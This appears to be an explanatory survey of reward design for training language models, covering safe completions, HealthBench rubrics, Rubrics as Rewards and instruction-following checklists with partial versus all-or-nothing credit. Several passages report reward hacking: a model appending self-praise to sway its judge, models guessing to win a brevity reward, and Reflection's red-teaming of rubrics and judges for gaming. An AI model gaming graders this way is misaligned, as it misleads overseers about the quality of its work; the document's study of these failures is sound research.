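Mu and colleagues say their method suits behaviour that can be clearly broken down into explicit, easily judged rules. They expect it to be harder to use for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest combining rule-based rewards with rewards based on human preferences. For example, a rule could forbid slang while human preferences cover overall coherence.

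Ranking the examples can be difficult, as well as wording the propositions. OpenAI derived its ranked examples from the rules themselves, so fitting the weights could only determine how strongly to enforce an order the company had already chosen. OpenAI can simply decide that a refusal with a lecture is worse than one with a polite apology. For essays, someone would first have to decide which of four competent drafts is best, and readers would disagree, so the fitted weights would reproduce the taste of whoever ranked the drafts.

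### Safe completions: multiplying instead of adding

OpenAI changed both the policy and the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the new method as the next step after rule-based rewards. Models trained to choose between complying and refusing had depended too much on how a user phrased a request. The earlier o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious. The new training focuses on what the answer contains, so the model can give general information while leaving out dangerous details.

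Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

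The invented scores below show how a product differs from a sum. Dividing the sum by two puts it on the same 0-to-1 scale as the product.

| Answer to a restricted request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
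| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The sum gives the harmful instructions almost as much reward as the bare refusal, and making them more detailed would always increase their reward. In the product, extra detail adds no reward once safety is 0. Giving safety 90% of the weight in the sum would cut the harmful answer's score to 0.10, but the bare refusal would then score 0.91 and the refusal with alternatives 0.96, so the model would gain little reward by being more useful.

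The product also has a weakness, because it reduces the reward to zero for safety violations only when safety is exactly 0. In the table, the answer with a borderline detail gets four times the reward of the bare refusal. A model that hasn't learned to offer good alternatives could therefore get more reward by breaking the policy slightly than by refusing outright. OpenAI reduces this risk by fine-tuning the model on refusals with alternatives before reinforcement learning.

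Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one with the older refusal training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two methods also used different fine-tuning examples, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores.

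More direct comparisons come from other tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares adding and multiplying rewards for the quality and variety of a model's answers. Multiplying gave better results on one benchmark and similar results on two others, and it removed the need to choose weights or match the two rewards' scales.

Adding rewards can fail much more badly when one is easier to earn than the other. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When the rewards were added, a small model learned to skip the working and guess. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Li and colleagues then gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct.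 With four attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58% of problems under this rule, compared with 22% under addition. Its answers under the rule were also 44% shorter than those of a model rewarded only for correctness.

This conditional rule would suit mathematics better than a plain product, which would give no reward to a correct answer that is too long. The choice between them depends on how much an answer is worth when it meets only one of the aims. A long correct proof is still valuable, but OpenAI has reason to give little reward to harmful instructions or to a refusal that offers no help.

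OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult conversations. That rate counts answers that don't break the policy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI still multiplies the two scores in training.

OpenAI has since rewarded qualities that would be hard to cover with a fixed list of propositions. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, using criteria written for each conversation. In a conversation about a medical study that the user couldn't find, one criterion required the model to clearly retract its earlier claim. These conversations made up 5% of the training data and replaced ordinary reinforcement learning data. The resulting model did better than a model trained without them on 44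 of 53 separately built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the conversations, so some of the gain may have come from the difficult situations themselves.

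## HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards: a separate weighted rubric for each question

OpenAI could reuse its 21 propositions because polite refusals are much alike, but good medical advice varies far more. Answers about a child's fever and about chest pain need different facts, and a criterion that fits both can hardly be more specific than "is accurate". In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers in which every conversation has its own rubric. Two months later Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had language models write similar rubrics for about 40,000 questions and used them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

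### HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. The users include patients and health professionals. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries developed the benchmark's 48,562 criteria. About 85% of the conversations are in English. Most are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of subject in real patients' messages.

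Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to score Google's AI search summaries on 3,474 of the benchmark's prompts. The rubrics for those prompts had a median of 12 criteria and ranged from 2 to 48. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for faults. The score is the total points for the criteria a response meets, divided by the sum of the positive points, as in the rice example with the tasting advice.

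In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through their own medical chatbot's answer to a clinician whose haemophilia patient has falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that won't stop.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met |
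| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | met |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | not met |

The answer earns 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. The physicians wrote one criterion that rewards calling for help at the start and another that penalizes leaving the call out, so omitting it lowers the score by 20 points. An answer with the fluids and the dose but no call for help would get 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, while one with only the call, placed at the start, would get 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. Putting the call at the end avoids the penalty but doesn't earn the 10 points. Pairing a positive criterion with a negative one can therefore make one instruction dominate a rubric without a veto.

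Ravichandran and colleagues set any answer's negative score to zero. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on a family of open medical models, follows OpenAI's published code and does this only to the average score over all conversations. The first method therefore treats a dangerous answer the same as a useless one, while the second lets it cancel some of the credit from other answers.

Criteria about omissions are easy to word badly. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of medical evidence summaries that uses the HealthBench formula, penalizes refusals to answer. When tested with empty answers, the judge counted them as refusals on 14 of 30 items. Rewording the criterion to require an explicit refusal fixed the problem.

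### How often physicians agree

OpenAI had physicians check answers against the consensus criteria, which produced 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at a rate in the same range.

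GPT-4.1 also had a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so always giving the more common verdict scores poorly. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

*MeditronFO* compared physicians with one another on the same measure and got 0.672, against 0.698 for its judge, Gemma-4-31B. The judge therefore predicted a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician did. That doesn't make it a better doctor, because a judge that always gives the typical verdict will match most individual physicians better than a physician with firm views will. The ranking can also change with the sample. On 52 conversations in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, the physicians reached 0.728 and the judges 0.667 to 0.674.

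In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Two people marking "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 35%, so the physicians did much better than chance but were still far from reliable. Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest comes from the particular case, as physicians disagree on borderline answers but not on clearly good or bad ones.

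Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can reduce missing context, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Disagreements over single criteria add up to differences in the total score. When two physicians applied the rubrics to the same answers for *JHealthBench-L*, their total scores differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1. With a cutoff of 0.7, many answers could pass under one physician's scoring and fail under the other's.

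The choice of judge can make a similar difference. *MeditronFO* reports three HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: 53.0% with GPT-4.1 as judge, 59.9% with Gemma-4-31B and 69.3% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. OpenAI's 53.0% comes from a different set of answers, but the other two judges scored the same ones. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

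Longer answers also tend to score higher, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In *MeditronFO*, fine-tuning on medical data raised one 70-billion-parameter model's score from 39.4% to 49.3%, while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Adjusting for length cut the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6.

### Having a model write the rubrics

Physician-written rubrics are too expensive for most training sets. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used GPT-4o to write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions and o3-mini to write them for 20,625 science questions. They gave the models each question with a reference answer from the dataset, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. They instructed the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, each clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

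The writer also gave each criterion one of four labels, which determined its weight in training.

| Label | Meaning | Share of medical criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical fact or safety check | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 34.1% | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 22.1% | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistake or omission | 13.1% | 0.9 |

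Gunjal and colleagues chose these weights by hand. The rubric writer had proposed numbers too, from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and −1 or −2 for pitfalls, but the experiments used only its labels. The hand-chosen weights made a pitfall count for nine-tenths as much as an essential criterion, up from at most two-fifths under the writer's numbers.

Under the instructions for medical rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. But the reward is the normalised weighted sum, so such an answer can still get most of the reward.

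### The bicarbonate example

In one medical question, the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies the base deficit, a measure of the acid excess, by body weight and by 0.3. Here that gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts). Correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first.

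The table applies the paper's weights to three invented answers. The first is thorough but never gives the recommended dose. The second gives the formula, the dose and a warning about overcorrection, with no further explanation. The third explains the calculation carefully and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | No dose | Brief and correct | Full 780 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
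| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met | not met |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | met | not met | not met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met | met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met | met |
| Warns about overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | met | met | not met |
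| Score | | 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81 | 2.9 ÷ 5.3 = 0.55 | 2.7 ÷ 5.3 = 0.51 |

The first answer doesn't answer the question, yet it scores far above the one that does. The third would give the patient about five times the recommended dose, yet it scores almost as well as the correct answer. A strict judge might give the third no credit for the calculation, because that criterion also includes mentioning the reduced dose, but it would still score 0.38.

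The dose would need a weight above 2.4, more than twice that of any other criterion, for the brief answer to score higher than the one with no dose. The rubric also credits nearly the same point twice, because an answer that explains why to correct only partly at first will almost certainly mention the danger of overcorrection. Together those two criteria are worth 1.6, more than the dose.

Another problem is that GPT-4o worded the pitfall as a fault: "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The table gives it a positive weight because Gunjal and colleagues say they reword faults as positive criteria, but their instructions to GPT-4o require pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A judge that took this wording literally would add 0.9 to the score of an answer that left out the warning.

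### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the labelled criteria and returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to a range of 0 to 1. For 16 answers to a question with a rubric of average length, explicit aggregation requires about 120 verdicts, while implicit aggregation requires 16 ratings.

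In the bicarbonate example, an implicit judge could give an answer without a dose a 3, whatever else it contains, or an 8 because its explanation is thorough.

Separate verdicts have a statistical advantage, which Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total is the variance for one criterion divided by

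effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For the bicarbonate rubric this is 28.09 ÷ 4.37, or about 6.4, compared with 7 if all the weights were equal, so the paper's weights lose very little of the benefit of averaging. But that benefit depends on the errors being independent. If confident writing biases the judge, the judge may wrongly pass the same answer on five criteria at once, and averaging won't help.

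### Training and results

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps of GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria.

In the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gunjal and colleagues report improving on the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Both gains came from implicit aggregation, which did better overall than the weighted sum. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as "contains correct information" and "is concise", did worse than the rubrics written for each question.

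The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have an answer key. GPT-4o-mini scored the HealthBench answers in both training and the final test, so if the model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's scoring mistakes, its HealthBench score would have gone up too.

A follow-up experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

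| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric, implicit aggregation | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the judge compares the answer with the reference directly, while in the bottom row only the model writing the rubric sees the reference. A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points over the plain rating, and the two together add 12. Much of the rubric's advantage over a plain rating therefore comes from giving the judge something specific to check against, which a reference answer can also provide. Where good reference answers exist, a rubric adds about 4 points more.

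Training with rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because the same group wrote the criteria for the test. Fine-tuning on expert answers without reinforcement learning gave only 20.4%, so the expert knowledge was more useful for grading the model's own attempts than as text to imitate.

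Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it had references. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, o3-mini's to 32.4% and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 31.9%. The lowest score without references was 31.1%, 3.1 points below GPT-4o's. Giving o3-mini the references raised the score from its rubrics by 3.5 points.

Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics help small judges most. A 7-billion-parameter judge shows the largest gain over the plain rating, 4.7 points, but a 14-billion-parameter judge gains only 0.1. With the rubrics, the 7-billion-parameter judge even produced a better model than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges did. This irregular pattern suggests considerable noise between training runs.

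In a separate test, rubrics helped judges of every size tell an expert's answer from a deliberately worsened copy. This test favours rubrics based on reference answers, because the expert's answer was presumably also the reference and so would meet most of the criteria automatically.

### What the ablations show

Gunjal and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the rubric and retraining the model on the HealthBench prompts to see how much those parts contributed.

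| Rubric | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 37.2% |
| No importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the labels seems to have helped slightly, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, but other results allow a rough estimate. *MeditronFO* reports a 95% interval of 32.1% to 36.6% for one model's score on 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, but the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. In Gunjal and colleagues' results, two apparently identical set-ups, both using o3-mini's rubrics with references, scored 35.9% and 37.2%, which suggests how large that variation can be.

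The 1.6-point difference between rubrics with and without labels is therefore too small to show that labels do harm, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. The 2.3-point drop with essential criteria alone is only slightly more convincing, but there is good reason to expect it, because HealthBench gives points for many lesser qualities that a model trained only on essential criteria gets no reward for learning.

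Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall criteria had little effect because good ones are hard to write. The writer has to predict the mistakes a model will make, which often takes human intuition and experience in the field. If that were the main problem, the physicians' rubrics should have done better than the synthetic ones, since many of their criteria describe faults, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two sets of rubrics differ in many other ways.

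The bicarbonate example suggests a simpler explanation. Its pitfall mostly repeats a positive criterion, so removing it would hardly change which answers score best. The judge may also have misread some pitfalls because of their clumsy wording. A direct test would keep the positive criteria fixed and compare three versions of the pitfalls: the originals, reworded versions, and new ones that physicians wrote after reading the model's mistakes.

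The labels may have had so little effect because answers that meet the heavily weighted criteria usually meet the others too. It also matters how the judge used the labels, and the paper doesn't state which aggregation method the ablation used. Under implicit aggregation, removing the labels deletes a few words from the judge's prompt, but the judge can still decide that a dose matters more than a remark about the base deficit. In that case, the experiment shows that the judge didn't need the labels, but it provides little evidence about numerical weights in a sum.

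Repeating each run several times and using a different judge for the final test would give more conclusive results. *Rubricon* (October 2026) partly addressed these problems. It trained the newer Qwen3.5-9B with rubrics from two automatic methods, kept everything else the same, sampled three answers per test prompt and reported intervals for the difference. But it used one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for both training and testing. This is a serious weakness because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on rubrics can lower a model's score on criteria it wasn't trained on.

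### Use in current models

Researchers have adopted the method widely in 2026. Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Only the judge, not the model in training, had access to the source passage, and it could give partial credit for a criterion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents. The comparisons are with the same model before this training, so they don't show whether a plain rating would have worked as well.

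Reflection's report on Beam suggests that developers train large models with rubrics for some tasks but not others. Reflection rewarded mathematics by checking the final answer and coding mainly by running tests. For tasks it couldn't check in these ways, especially professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, it used a separate rubric for each task. One company's report can't establish what others do, and *MeditronFO*'s medical models learned from another model's answers without any rubric reward. But OpenAI also used criteria written for each conversation in its experiments with beneficial traits, which suggests that Reflection isn't alone in using separate rubrics.

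Reflection's rubrics for professional work have weighted criteria and penalties, like HealthBench's. The weights are meant to reflect how much a mistake would matter in the job. A judge with access to tools opens the files, checks the calculations and sources, and scores each criterion. The reward is 1 if the total score reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so partial credit counts only if it helps an answer reach the cutoff. Reflection chose the cutoff through experiments on how stable and effective training was.

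A cutoff doesn't repair a badly weighted rubric. With a cutoff of 0.8, the bicarbonate answer without a dose would get the full reward and the brief, correct answer would get nothing. Reflection therefore tested its rubrics before using them, by having AI attackers look for ways to earn credit without doing the work. Two judges then scored the same files, one against the rubric and the other against the purpose of the task, and any disagreement suggested that the rubric might need fixing. During training, another judge looked for attempts to game the criteria and set the reward to zero when it found one.

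Reflection also used rubrics to help choose examples for fine-tuning Beam. For open-ended questions about long documents, it sampled several answers from an open model, had a judge score them against a rubric for that task, and kept the best answer if its score passed a cutoff. For prompts with many instructions, it used about 22 criteria per prompt and gave a reward only when an answer met all of them.

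For ordinary conversation, Reflection went back to a fixed rubric. Its judge compares Beam's answer with one from another model on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and picks one of five levels from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring answers one at a time had worked less well because it squeezed the rewards within each GRPO group into about a quarter of the available range. Reflection also collected new human ratings every two weeks and found that coverage had the most influence on people's overall preferences when Beam's answers were weak, but focus became more important as the answers improved. Weights fitted to the early ratings would therefore have gone out of date during development.

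## Instruction-following checklists: choosing training pairs and requiring every item

A request such as "write a 150-word invitation in rhyme, with no exclamation marks" contains most of the criteria for grading the response. These criteria are easier to check than those for medical advice, because a program can count the words and a judge needs no expert knowledge to recognise a rhyme. Researchers have used such checklists both to select training examples and as rewards. Their experiments are the most direct comparisons so far between giving partial credit and rewarding only responses that meet every criterion.

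### From a request to a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small Qwen models first answered each request. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read these answers of mixed quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each resulting question a weight from 0 to 100. The simplest alternative is to have a model write the questions from the request alone, but these may do little more than repeat the request. When the team compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests, it preferred its own 56% of the time and the simpler ones 38%. They differed most in how often each item tested only one thing.

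In early experiments, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The team therefore added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. This item measures whether the answer addresses the request directly, avoids excessive or off-topic material, and suits the context.

The 72-billion-parameter model is also the judge. It scores an answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the mean is the item's score. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the model also writes a small program to check it. The program's result, 0 or 100, is averaged with the judge's score. The answer's total score is the weighted average over all items.

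One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The first answer was correct and the second was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both 100 without a checklist, but 95.2 and 0 with one. The program also gave both 100, so a mechanical check can be wrong too.

### Which pairs survive

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, writes two answers to each request. The team ranks the pairs by the largest difference between the two answers on any single checklist item and keeps the top 40%, or about 52,000 pairs. It labels the answer with the higher total score in each pair as the better one. It then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

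Unlike a cutoff on web text, this filter selects pairs by how much their answers differ, so it can keep a pair of poor answers if one is much worse than the other on some checklist item.

The filter and the label also use different numbers, which can conflict. Suppose a checklist has two items of equal weight. Answer A scores 100 and 40, and answer B scores 35 and 100. The pair easily passes the filter, but the totals are 70 and 67.5, so the label depends on a difference of 2.5 points. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried ranking pairs by the difference in their totals. The choice of rule made almost no difference when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. Discarding 90% made results much worse under either rule. They suggest that a model needs some harder pairs, but having only about 13,000 pairs left could also explain the drop.

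### Checklists against reward models

For comparison, the team repeated the procedure using scores from two leading reward models, which predict human preferences, and from the same judge without a checklist. FollowBench measures how often an answer meets every constraint in a request, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare a model's answers to general requests with another model's answers. The Arena-Hard figures below are adjusted for style, and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

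| Source of the scores | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is too broad. Checklists did best on the two tests of detailed instructions, which also grade answers against lists of requirements, but Skywork did best on the two general tests. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on every benchmark. They raised the average on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it by about a point.

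The last two rows are the best evidence for the effect of the checklist itself, because the same judge gives 25 scores in both. Adding the checklist raised results by 5 points on FollowBench and 8 on InFoBench.

The reward models, however, were better at predicting which of two answers annotators preferred. On a set of difficult chat examples, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist score 80.7%. So a more accurate predictor of preferences doesn't always train a better model.

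Scoring all the answers took about four days on eight H100 processors. Taking 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. Averaging many scores may matter most when an item is open to interpretation.

### Meta's test of partial credit

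In *AdvancedIF* (November 2025), Meta researchers He, Li and colleagues used checklists directly as the reward. They first built a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, for which human experts wrote the prompts and criteria. The conversations average 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the category, and an answer counts as a success only if it meets all of them.

For training, the team used other prompts written by people and had a fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick write the criteria. It trained a second copy of Llama 4 Maverick as the judge. Before this training, the judge agreed poorly with human experts, with an F1 of 0.515. Fine-tuning on the experts' verdicts and reasons raised this to 0.656, and reinforcement learning that rewarded each verdict matching the expert's raised it to 0.728. The team used a different judge for the final benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.723. Gunjal and colleagues,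 by contrast, tested their model with the same judge that had trained it.

The team compared three rewards. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is the share of criteria met, and the hybrid is the average of the two.

| Reward | Single-turn requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
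| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

All-or-nothing scored 4.5 points higher than partial credit, and the averages fall in the order one would expect if stricter rewards work better. But the three hybrid scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, which would put the hybrid below partial credit. The partial-credit row also shows a fall of 11 points on single-turn requests and a gain of 13 on instructions from earlier turns. In every other row the single-turn score is the highest, so these two numbers may have been swapped. A swap would leave the average unchanged, but the individual columns deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

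He and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that the benchmark requires every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trains the model on exactly what the test measures. This is convincing, but it also limits the finding, because a test that gave partial credit might have narrowed the gap. The second is that partial credit adds noise because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. This is less convincing, because an all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and a single mistake can change the whole result.

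### The arithmetic of requiring everything

With an all-or-nothing reward, adding criteria makes it much more likely that a GRPO group contains no successful answer. If a model meets each of eight criteria 90% of the time, independently, 43% of its answers pass (0.9⁸), and only 1% of groups of eight answers contain no success. With 22 criteria, about the number Reflection used for prompts with many instructions, 10% of answers pass, and 44% of such groups contain no success.

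Requiring every item amplifies the errors of even a fairly accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer passes all eight only 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the time. Under partial credit, the same mistakes would lower a perfect answer's reward by 3% on average. Random rejections mostly slow training, since they don't let bad answers pass, but systematic ones would teach the model to avoid whatever the judge wrongly rejects.

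When one criterion is much harder than the rest, all-or-nothing scoring has the advantage of giving the model more reward for improving on it. Suppose the model independently meets each of seven criteria 90% of the time and the eighth only 30% of the time, so that 14% of answers pass. Raising the eighth to 40% would add 4.8 percentage points to the pass rate, while raising one of the others to 100% would add only 1.6. Under partial credit, either improvement would add 1.25 points to the average score.

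### When partial credit stalls

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that partial credit can hinder a model's training. In their simplest case, training strengthens each kind of answer in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, defined here as its reward minus the average reward.

In an invented example, two constraints are each worth 0.5. At first, 60% of the model's answers meet only the easy constraint, 2% meet both, and 38% meet neither, so the average reward is 0.32.

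| Kind of answer | Probability | Advantage with partial credit | Push | Advantage with all-or-nothing | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both | 0.02 | +0.68 | +0.014 | +0.98 | +0.020 |
| Meets only the easy one | 0.60 | +0.18 | +0.108 | −0.02 | −0.012 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the half-right answers about eight times as strongly as the fully right ones because they are so common. Half-right answers can come to dominate the model's output before it has been trained much on the harder constraint. The all-or-nothing reward makes them less likely.

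The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests that all carried the same two constraints. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well. With some unequal pairs, however, the model quickly learned both constraints from partial credit but failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

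Bhattarai and colleagues point out that partial credit is most useful early in training, when most answers are imperfect, because it can still rank them. For models that almost never produce a complete answer, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward did better than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

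Later results on AdvancedIF show a smaller difference than Meta's. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trained three small models with each reward separately. With the all-or-nothing reward, two Qwen models scored 1.3 and 1.2 points higher than with partial credit, and a Llama model scored 1.0 point lower. On another instruction-following test, the Llama model scored 66.8 with all-or-nothing and 56.9 with partial credit, after its partial-credit training became unstable.

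The paper suggests that partial credit is ambiguous because two answers can get the same score for meeting entirely different criteria. To address this, it uses a separate model trained to identify which words in an answer met or broke each criterion, and gives those words an extra reward or penalty. With this addition, partial credit did slightly better than all-or-nothing scoring on AdvancedIF for both Qwen models and slightly worse for the Llama model. Some of the apparent weakness of partial credit may therefore come from spreading the reward over the whole answer.

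### Answers that praised themselves

Early in Meta's experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, and the judge sometimes scored these answers higher than they deserved. Training the judge helped. He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd additions such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence be complete.

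One prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the trained model followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set several times until the text broke off. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. The team reports that the criteria solved the problem, but it gives examples rather than a count of how often self-praise occurred before and after.

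Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails any added criterion loses the whole reward. With partial credit, each added criterion would have much less effect. If a rubric had eight ordinary criteria and these two, self-praise would reduce the reward by a tenth, so an answer that passed two criteria it should have failed by praising itself would still score higher overall. Viswanathan and colleagues' extra item has a similar limit because, even at its maximum weight, it is only one part of an average.

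### A small run on the same prompts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used partial credit to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, with another 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, at a total cost of about $12. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the last two passes.

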